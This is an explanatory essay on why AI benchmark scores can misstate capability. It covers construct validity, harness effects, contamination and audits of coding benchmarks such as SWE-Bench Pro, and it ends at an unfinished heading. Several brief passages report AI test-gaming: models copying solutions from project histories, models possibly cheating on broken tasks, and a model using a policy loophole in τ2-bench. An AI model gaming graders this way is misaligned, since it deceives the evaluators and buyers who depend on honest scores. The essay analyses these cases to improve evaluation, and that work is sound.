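# Why AI benchmark scores can misstate real-world capability, and how to test unconventional problem-solving

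## What a benchmark score is taken to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and journalists use the scores to rank products. Regulators use benchmarks too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act refers to them as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk.

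Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace benchmarking to DARPA, the American military's research agency. Researchers had promised it machine translation and object recognition within a few years, but its staff had no good way to measure progress. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted what came to be called the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and a referee scores each entry on data the competitors have not seen. This framework compares methods on one concrete task. People now take such scores as evidence that a system can reason or do professional work, and those conclusions need much more support.

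### The parts of a benchmark

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at the AI company OpenAI released GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. In one problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find the total, which is 72. Every problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all.

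The *task* is to answer such a question in a few words or a number. The *grader*, which decides whether an answer counts as correct, is here a program that accepts a final answer only if it exactly matches a stored one. The *metric* is the share of test problems for which the grader accepts the answer. The *construct* is the ability that the test is meant to measure, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), calls this test's construct "multi-step mathematical reasoning".

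Errors can arise between any two of these parts. GSM8K's grader reads only the last number, so it marks a solution correct even if the reasoning is flawed, and Cobbe and colleagues observed some solutions like this. A model may also reason well but get the wrong number because of a multiplication error. This happened so often in 2021 that Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator. Two laboratories could therefore report different scores for equally good reasoning if only one supplied a calculator.

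### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They asked readers to imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, that correlation fully describes how well it works. If someone claims that the test measures *proneness to anxiety*, more evidence becomes relevant, because the test could instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. Under the anxiety interpretation, scores should correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a person is, but not with social class or career plans.

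Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl remarked that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, so long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about. A test of "reasoning" has no single outcome of that kind to check against, so the case for its validity has to rest on several kinds of evidence. Writers classify this evidence in slightly different ways, and the list below follows Bean and colleagues.

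A test has *content validity* if its items represent everything the test is meant to cover. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that a benchmark made only of AIME problems would not predict how well a model does with larger numbers.

A score has *predictive validity* if it predicts some further result. Scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models must sort into 1,000 classes, have done this well. In one study that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, 16 models ranked in almost the same order on other image collections as on ImageNet.

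*Ecological validity* is how closely the test resembles the setting where people will use the system. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, contrasts questions about a legal text that the examiner supplies with a real research request, which calls for current authorities, live searching and a memo with citations. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination (invented content) because of how they had built them. Researchers who tested the tools found hallucinations on more than 17% of their legal queries.

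The last two parts concern how benchmarks relate to each other. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same construct should rank systems alike, while *discriminant validity* means that tests of different constructs should rank them less alike. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to look for both. Reasoning benchmarks agreed fairly well with one another. Benchmarks of refusal, which test whether a model declines harmful requests, often did not agree, although Desai and colleagues allow that refusal may have several aspects.

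One example of a discriminant failure is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct response is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy tracked rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were also hard to tell apart, possibly because of a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind many different scores.

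*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can be reliable, returning the same score on every run, and still miss much of the construct it is meant to measure.

### Three claims from one number

Suppose model A scores 90% on GSM8K and model B scores 80%. Someone may conclude that A is better than B at this kind of problem (*rank*), that A will solve nine in ten of the problems a tutor's pupils bring (*level*), or that A is good at reasoning (*general ability*). The validity of each claim has to be judged separately, because the same test can support one but not another.

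Freiesleben and Zezulka write the common form as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where *M(F)* stands for the measured scores of a set of models *F*, *A* for the assumptions, and *I* for the inference. The bolder the inference, the longer the list of assumptions. To get from the score to fresh items of the same sort, it is enough that the test data are independent of the model, that the items are independent draws from one distribution, and that there are plenty of them. To get to other tasks, performance must also hold up when the data and the question change. To get to the construct, the task, the data and the metric must all represent it properly, which is partly a matter of argument and cannot be read off any table of results.

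A benchmark can rank models correctly but misstate how accurate they will be on new data, as happened with ImageNet. Researchers built a new test set following the original procedure and tried well-known models on it. The models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Newer, more accurate models lost less, though they would have been expected to lose more if the field had gradually overfitted to the old test. The researchers therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the images. The old scores were reliable for choosing between two models but not for predicting a model's error rate, even on a test set made to match the original as closely as possible.

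Level claims about working life go even further. Reynolds lays out the usual chain: benchmark answers, the output of a product built on the model, that output after a person has reviewed it, and the consequences. Each stage can have a sound study behind it without the studies connecting one stage to the next. A benchmark may measure the bare model, while a law firm measures memos that its lawyers have corrected. The firm's result may be all it needs, but the benchmark score adds no support for it.

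The claim that benchmark scores show general ability has drawn the most direct criticism. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, then finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper argues that any dataset is finite, specific and made by particular people in a particular place. Because "general" ability has no such limits, it argues, no dataset can represent it, however many tasks are added.

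The contents of some well-known benchmarks were chosen haphazardly. GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, began as 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. Licensing problems and awkward file formats ruled out some of the proposals. In a 2011 version of the image dataset ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

A finite set of questions can represent something larger if it is sampled properly. A poll of a thousand people can represent a country because pollsters know what the population is and have a rule for drawing from it. Cronbach and Meehl required the same for content validity, with a defined universe of items and systematic sampling from it. Somebody could do that for school arithmetic, but nobody has done it for "language understanding" or "reasoning", so the objection to finite tests seems right for those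 abilities. Reynolds reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A run of correct answers fits the descriptions "good at legal reasoning" and "good at questions about a supplied text" equally well, and more questions of the same type will never show which is correct.

Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks but tie them to concrete, well-scoped tasks, and use other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for anything broader. Bean and colleagues similarly judge GSM8K to be generally valid as a test of grade school mathematics, but find its validity unclear when people use it as a test of "logical reasoning". Salaudeen and colleagues make the same point with the International Mathematical Olympiad. A high score there is decent evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra, but does not on its own establish that the system reasons about mathematics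 as well as a human expert.

### Harness, contamination and saturation

Rank is the most modest of the three claims, but it also holds only under certain conditions. A language model by itself only produces text. During a test, software called the *harness* (or scaffold) assembles the model's input, runs the tools it calls, retries after errors and determines when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The model scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code.

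It is less clear how much this changes rankings. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models in three harness settings and got the same order each time. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings agree when only the harness changes. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, its estimates ranged from 0.85 on one benchmark to 0.15 on another, though the low figure is very uncertain. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) fairly objects that much of this literature doesn't check how much a score moves when the same model runs again in the same harness. It included such reruns and used a larger pool of tasks, and eight of its twelve differences between harnesses were 5 points or less, so the 10-point case is probably not typical. There is also no standard correction, since in *SciWorkBench* (2026) the same change of harness did not consistently help or hurt across models. A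 gap of a few points between two models tested in different harnesses is therefore weak evidence about the models.

Faults in the computing set-up can also affect scores. Anthropic found that up to 6% of tasks in its runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, failed because of such faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer it was supposed to work out, which breaks the assumption that the test and the model are independent. Bean and colleagues report that scores drop significantly on newly written problems similar to those in GSM8K, and they think contamination is the likely reason. It can happen even when developers act in good faith. Contamination raises scores, and it also distorts rankings if some models have seen more of the test than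 others.

A benchmark is *saturated* when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. On MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87%. As a working rule, Desai and colleagues dropped any benchmark where the scaled gap between the best and median models fell below 0.05, which removed four of their 56. Saturation can come quickly. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, from what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (adjustable numbers) to solve 80% of GSM8K. Far smaller models passed 80% within two years. A saturated test may still indicate how well a system performs on that narrow task, but it is not much use for ranking systems.

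### Solutions the test did not expect

Contamination makes a system look better than it is. A test can also make a system look worse than it is, most easily when the system does something the test's designers had not thought of.

Most problems have a *conventional solution*, the method that most competent solvers try first. An *unconventional solution* does the task within the rules, using a method few solvers would try. An *exploit* satisfies the grader without doing the task, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers. Many graders do not check whether the task was done within the rules, which is what separates an unconventional solution from an exploit.

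GSM8K grades only the final answer. A model that reaches 72 by an ingenious method gets the same mark as one that uses the obvious method or makes a lucky mistake, so the score gives no information about ingenuity. Another problem arises when a question has several good answers but the grader stores only one. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, though roughly 20% of the pictures have more than one plausible label. A model passes if that label is among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a dog in a street, labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses two other schnauzers, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign fails, while one that guesses "miniature schnauzer", a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan gets full marks.

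AI agents act over many steps, and benchmarks for them are often scored against an expected course of events. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy while working on a flight-booking task in the customer-service benchmark τ2-bench. The benchmark recorded a failure, but Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the user. Whether it was an unconventional solution or an exploit depends on the rules. If the written policy allowed the move, the model kept to the rules and the grader was wrong. An airline that had meant to forbid the move might disagree. Someone would have to read both the policy and the record of what the model did to decide.

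## Audits of benchmark design, coverage and test items

An audit examines a benchmark itself instead of the models tested on it. Some auditors compare how researchers designed hundreds of benchmarks. Others go through a single benchmark task by task, reading the instructions and checking whether the grader marks answers correctly.

### How researchers design benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues audits benchmark design. They started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut them to 522 by discarding papers that did not fit, such as those on speed or energy use. Then 29 specialists reviewed these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered questions about what each benchmark's designers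 wanted to measure, its tasks, its metric and the evidence for its validity.

Many of these questions call for judgement. To see how far the specialists agreed, the team had a random sample of 46 papers reviewed twice. Agreement averaged 0.524 on a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which allows for the agreement that guessing would produce. If two reviewers give the same answer on a share *p* of the papers, and the question has *k* possible answers, then

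$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

Random answering gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. That is moderate agreement, so the percentages below are approximate, especially where the question was a matter of opinion.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark measured, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. One contested term is "harmlessness", which has no meaning that everyone accepts.

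Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer somebody's question. More used exam-style questions (36.9%) or artificial tasks (40.7%), such as reading an invented conversation and working out what each speaker believes. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling to choose items, while 12.3% consisted entirely of items from easily available datasets and another 27.0% relied on such datasets in part.

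Exact matching, which GSM8K uses, was by far the most common scoring method. It appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 40.7%. Many tests may therefore have the same problem as ImageNet with questions that have several good answers.

Only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, or 4 points, so another model that scores 84% on the same test may be no better. Bean and colleagues warn in their summary that many reported "wins" could be due to chance.

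The review has some gaps of its own. It stops in 2024, and it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, some of which developers quote widely. Bean and colleagues also based their eight recommendations on what they found in papers, and have not shown that following them produces better predictions. As advice on design, though, they are sensible:

1. Define the ability precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
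2. Keep other abilities out of the score. A model that reasons well may fail because it can't produce the required output format, so designers should test formatting separately or allow retries.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, and include rewordings of the same question, since small changes in wording can throw a model off.
4. If the items come from an older dataset, explain what has changed and compare results on the old and new versions.
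5. Check for contamination, and keep some items private.
6. Report the number of items and the uncertainty of each score. Where people rate the answers, report how much they disagree.
7. Study the errors. If most failures on a reasoning test turn out to be formatting mistakes, the test needs changing.
8. Argue for the benchmark's validity, including why these tasks and this metric suit the ability in question.

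Bean and colleagues applied the list to GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Its makers had written the problems from scratch and compared models over several runs, but had not analysed the errors. Bean and colleagues also suggested letting a model answer with an expression for the grader to calculate. In the problem about hair clips, a model could then write 48 + 48/2, and an addition error would no longer count against its reasoning.

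### Coverage of working life

Even if few benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, a large collection of them might cover a good deal of ordinary work. In October 2026, the company Mercor tried to measure how much in *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which compares 29 benchmarks with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides the workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks they involve.

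Mercor sells evaluation and training data to AI laboratories and other businesses, so it could sell the tests that the map shows are missing. The map also includes Mercor's own APEX benchmarks. Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, partly to expand its work on evaluations.

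To map the benchmarks' coverage, Mercor had a language model tag each prompt with every O\*NET task that seemed to correspond to it. A task counted as covered if at least five prompts had its tag. By this rule, the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and at least one task in some 208 occupations. Using estimates of how long workers spend on each task, Mercor concluded that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

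This may overstate the gap. Mercor calls the results provisional, and its selection of 29 benchmarks leaves out saturated ones, which may cover easier tasks. It also limited the number per field so that software would not dominate. The working hours include manual labour, which tests for software agents could hardly cover.

Other choices make coverage look better than it is. One of the O\*NET tasks for lawyers is to interpret laws, rulings and regulations for individuals and businesses, and five prompts are a small sample of that work. An occupation also counts as covered if only one of its tasks is covered. Mercor had human experts check the language model's tags only on the APEX benchmarks. O\*NET's task list is also incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) describes a Stanford working paper in which researchers interviewed workers in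 six occupations and found 79 tasks that O\*NET lacked.

The 90% is therefore a rough figure. The uneven coverage is more convincing, because it appears even though Mercor limited the number of benchmarks in each field. In computing and mathematics, 29 of 36 occupations had some coverage, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Six of the 22 job families had none. Lawyers' work was well covered, but the work of legal secretaries and court clerks was hardly covered at all, although AI could affect all three jobs to a similar degree. For an employer of court clerks, a model's average score mostly reflects performance on other jobs.

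### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Software has more benchmarks than any other field, and auditors have examined some of them item by item. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In such a project, someone reports a problem in an *issue*, and a programmer proposes a change to the code in a *pull request*, often with automatic tests to show that the change works. The benchmark gives a model the issue and the old code, and the grader then applies the model's change and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set failed on the old code and should now pass, while the other passed before and should still pass, to show that the change has not broken anything. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

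Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers to each task. In 2024 it published the 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

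This figure applies only to the 138 problems audited. It comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The error rate for the whole benchmark may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362. Three engineers had reviewed each faulty problem in 2024 and missed the faults, probably because a fault is much easier to see once a capable model has failed the same task dozens of times.

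One faulty task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue asks for a diagram to show certain type information. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though the issue never mentions it. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check what its code does. Another task comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark describes only one. Models often fixed the issue described and then failed the tests for the other two.

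OpenAI also found signs of contamination, and it advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on the 731 public tasks of that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, an automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed:

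- AI agents ran the tests, searched the surrounding code and studied the failed attempts. A researcher read their reports and made the final decision. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers examined each task and formed a view of it before they saw the automated analysis. This route found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The engineers judged the tasks more harshly than the agents did, but both groups found broadly the same kinds of fault. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

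The faults were mostly of four kinds. *Overly strict tests* require details that the instructions do not mention, like the function name in pylint. *Underspecified prompts* omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably guess, as in SymPy. *Misleading prompts* point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Any of these three can make the grader reject good work. *Low-coverage tests* check too little of what the task requires, and so accept incomplete work. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%.

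The scores show that a model can pass broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the agents' count, low-coverage tests can explain about 30 of those. The others had faults that should have made them harder to pass, so the model may have guessed the missing requirement, remembered it, or cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

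OpenAI has an interest in blaming these tests because it sells models that fail them. But faults in the tests also make its own high scores less meaningful, and anyone can check the faults in the pylint and SymPy tasks.

### False rejection and false acceptance

A grader can mark a valid solution wrong (a *false rejection*) or an invalid solution right (a *false acceptance*). An invented example shows how a single test can produce both errors.

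Suppose a shop's website sends two newsletters to customers who signed up twice, once as Ana@example.com and once as ana@example.com. The task is to make sure that each customer gets one copy. The programmer who originally fixed this wrote a function called `remove_duplicates`, which cleans the list before the website sends anything, and added this test:

```python
from shop.mail import remove_duplicates

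def test_newsletter():
    result = remove_duplicates(["Ana@example.com", "ana@example.com"])
    assert len(result) == 1
```

One model leaves the list alone and instead changes the sending function to record each address it has already sent to, ignoring differences in capitalization, and skip repeats. Every customer now gets one newsletter, but the model still fails because its code contains no function called `remove_duplicates`. This is a false rejection caused by an overly strict test.

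A second model does write a function called `remove_duplicates`, perhaps because the name is obvious, but the function compares each address only with the one before it. The test list has two identical addresses side by side, so the function removes one and passes. On the real list, other customers come between Ana's two entries, so she still gets two newsletters. The test's low coverage has led to a false acceptance.

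A better test would look at what the website sends:

```python
from shop.mail import send_newsletter

def test_one_copy_each():
    sent = send_newsletter(
        ["Ana@example.com", "ben@example.com", "ana@example.com"])
    assert len(sent) == 2
```

If `send_newsletter` was already part of the website and returns the messages it sends, this test accepts the first model's solution and catches the second model's mistake. But a third model might merge duplicate customers when they sign up, so the list never contains the same person twice. The test supplies its own list, so it would reject that solution. Whether the rejection is fair depends on what the shop asked for. Designers can make a grader more tolerant of unexpected methods, but they have to decide in advance where in the system to check the result, and a valid method may solve the problem elsewhere.

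OpenAI explains that programmers tend to write the tests in real pull requests to confirm one particular change, not to judge other ways of solving the problem. A benchmark built from these tests therefore penalises unconventional solutions more than conventional ones. False acceptances also seem to be common, since project maintainers recruited for METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) rejected many changes that had passed the SWE-bench grader.

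### Cheaper audits and public verdicts

OpenAI's second audit took five engineers per task, and few organisations can afford that for every benchmark they use. Stanford AI Lab describes an alternative that searches the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models for suspicious questions. For instance, if strong models keep missing a question that weak ones get right, the stored answer may be wrong. A language model first checks the suspicious questions, and human experts review those that remain. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method flagged were flawed.

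Human review is still necessary because a question can produce unusual results without being faulty. It may require an ability that the other questions don't test, or reward an approach that most strong models don't try. Removing such questions automatically would discard items that could reveal unconventional problem-solving.

Language models can also inspect the graders directly. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor used them to check the graders of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Its makers had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task, but the audit still flagged 15 tasks, two of which were false alarms.

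Until recently, people who read benchmark scores had no single place to look up an audit. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, began publishing its own audits, called Benchmark Reviews. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, introduced them as a consistent source of information about benchmark quality. Each review ends in a verdict of "Verified", "Flawed" or not enough information. Two weeks later Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, announced four new gradings, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Four more benchmarks had published too little for a verdict, which is itself a problem for anyone who relies on their scores.

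An earlier review by Epoch AI called the error rate of SWE-bench Verified relatively low, and the organisation estimated it at 5–10%. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, still gives that estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI also found problems in FrontierMath, its own collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, about 42% of them had errors serious enough to require correction or removal, and a revised version came out in June 2026. Specialists wrote the problems specifically for FrontierMath, so the errors can't be attributed to material borrowed from elsewhere.

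### From faults to rankings

The day after OpenAI's second audit, the software company Hyrax published *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), which argues that the benchmark's faults invalidate decisions across the industry about which coding tools to use. A count of broken tasks cannot establish that, because a buyer choosing between two models needs only their ranking to be right.

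A little algebra shows when the order survives. Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model really solves, *r* the share of its valid solutions that the grader rejects, and *a* the share of its failed attempts that the grader accepts. The model's score is then

$$s = p(1-r) + (1-p)a = a + (1-r-a)\,p.$$

If *r* and *a* are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, a model that solves more tasks always gets a higher score. Suppose the grader rejects 20% of valid solutions (*r* = 0.2) and accepts 10% of failed attempts (*a* = 0.1). Two models that solve 80% and 70% of the tasks will score 66% and 59%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the ranking stays the same.

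The models' ranking can change if grading errors affect them differently. Suppose the better model often uses methods that the test's designers did not foresee, so the grader rejects 35% of its valid solutions. Its score falls to 54%, and the weaker model overtakes it. Memory can have a similar effect. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the instructions do not specify. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the project's release notes while solving the task. A model without that memory could fail despite writing equally good code.

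Correcting a flawed test and scoring the models again shows how much the flaws affected the results, and the effect varies widely. Epoch AI leaves out 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that do not run reliably on its computers, and calculates that dropping them would move one model's published score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Stanford University (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers corrected one benchmark. The Stanford report is a press article, which is likely to feature a striking case, so most corrections probably change results less than that.

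Rescoring models after removing faulty tasks is fair only if the choice of tasks to audit didn't favor any model. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed. Removing the faulty ones would help o3 most, while any faulty tasks that o3 passed and other models failed would stay in the test. Checking only failures also misses most of the wrong solutions that a test accepts, because they are recorded as passes. An audit meant to correct a ranking therefore needs to cover every task, or a random sample, and examine passes as closely as failures.

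## Experiments that change the test and measure again

An audit can find test items in a model's training data, but it can't measure how much they raised the model's score. Researchers measure that with experiments in which they either alter the test for the same model or train the model further and give it the same test.

If a model scores 80% on a test because it has the ability, it should score about 80% on new questions that are equally hard. When the score drops instead, the drop can be written as

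$$s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}} = m + d + e,$$

where *m* is the advantage of having met the old questions, *d* is any extra difficulty in the new ones, and *e* is chance. Experimenters want to know *m*, so they match the difficulty as closely as they can and use enough questions to keep chance small. They also have to use the same harness throughout, since changing it can move a score by itself.

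### New problems of the same kind

In 2024 the data company Scale AI had people write a new counterpart to GSM8K, the school mathematics test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which the team modelled on the rebuilding of ImageNet. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and then, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, so the team dropped more problems until the sizes matched. The remaining 1,205 became GSM1k.

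People shown four GSM8K problems and one from the newer GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both tests.

Some models nevertheless did up to 8 points worse on it. The difference between two scores near 80% on tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain a drop of one or two points but not 8. Scores fell at almost every model size in the Phi and Mistral families. Drops also tended to be larger in models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's problems (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that these models had partly memorised the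 problems.

The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Their developers may have been more careful about training data, or the models may have been able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large showed no drop while Mistral's smaller models did, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for only one of its models. Even the models whose scores dropped could do some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Memorisation had probably raised some scores enough to change the ranking of models that were a few points apart.

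*Excess Separability* (2026) is more cautious about the cause. A drop in scores might come from a difference in difficulty that the checks missed, or from models adapting to GSM8K's phrasing, and scores alone can't identify the cause. The paper proposes looking for signs of contamination in the models' internal activity instead.

*MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested a range of then-recent models on altered versions of GSM8K and reported that all of them lost accuracy. Some of those versions added one or two steps to each problem, so lower scores on those may only reflect harder questions. GSM8K is also saturated, with reported scores above 95% for the leading models by June 2024. A harder benchmark needs its own set of new, comparable problems, which stay fresh only while they are secret. Scale AI kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025.

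### The same problems, reworded

A program can produce variants of a problem much faster than people can write new problems by hand. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. In the hair clip problem, the girl could get a new name and sell clips to 36 friends instead of 48. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 problems. The 25 models in the study generally did worse on these than on the originals. In a separate version, the team added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. The team took the results as evidence that language models have limited powers of logical reasoning.

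The first of these findings has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one problem resemble each other, so 5,000 variants carry much less information than 5,000 separate problems. Their statistical model therefore gives each original problem its own level of difficulty:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = b_i + \beta V.$$

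Here *b<sub>i</sub>* is how easy problem *i* is for the model, *V* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and *β* is the effect of changing the names and numbers. That effect was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models.

The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Długosz and colleagues measured this by summing the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so that 48 counts for about 1.7 and 480 for about 2.7. After they controlled for this, half of the remaining effects were no longer significant. Some of the drop that Mirzadeh and colleagues attributed to weak reasoning was therefore due to extra difficulty, the *d* in the first equation. The prompt format also mattered. In five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of the four alternative prompts the team tried, two of which asked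 for the solution as computer code.

New names and numbers may still affect the other models, because a drop of a few points is easy to miss with only 100 underlying problems. Długosz and colleagues also did not examine the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops.

In August 2026, Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* tested distractions again on the same 100 problems. Golsefid made 4,473 altered versions, most of them graded by severity, and looked for the severity at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. The stronger of the four models coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and layout changes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant and padded text well, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did not. So some models still have the weakness that Mirzadeh and colleagues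 found, but it is not a general property of language models. All four models were at least a year old by then, and newer ones may well do better.

Every model failed on two kinds of altered problem. One kind added conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of the problem. A model that follows the order may still be able to do the arithmetic, so failure here is mainly evidence about which instructions it follows. The other kind had an impossible premise, like a boy with six apples eating nine of them. The models tended to calculate an answer without flagging the impossibility. GSM8K can't reveal that weakness because all its problems are meant to have answers. Golsefid found that the same models were much better at detecting when a problem lacked essential information.

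### Equal practice for every model

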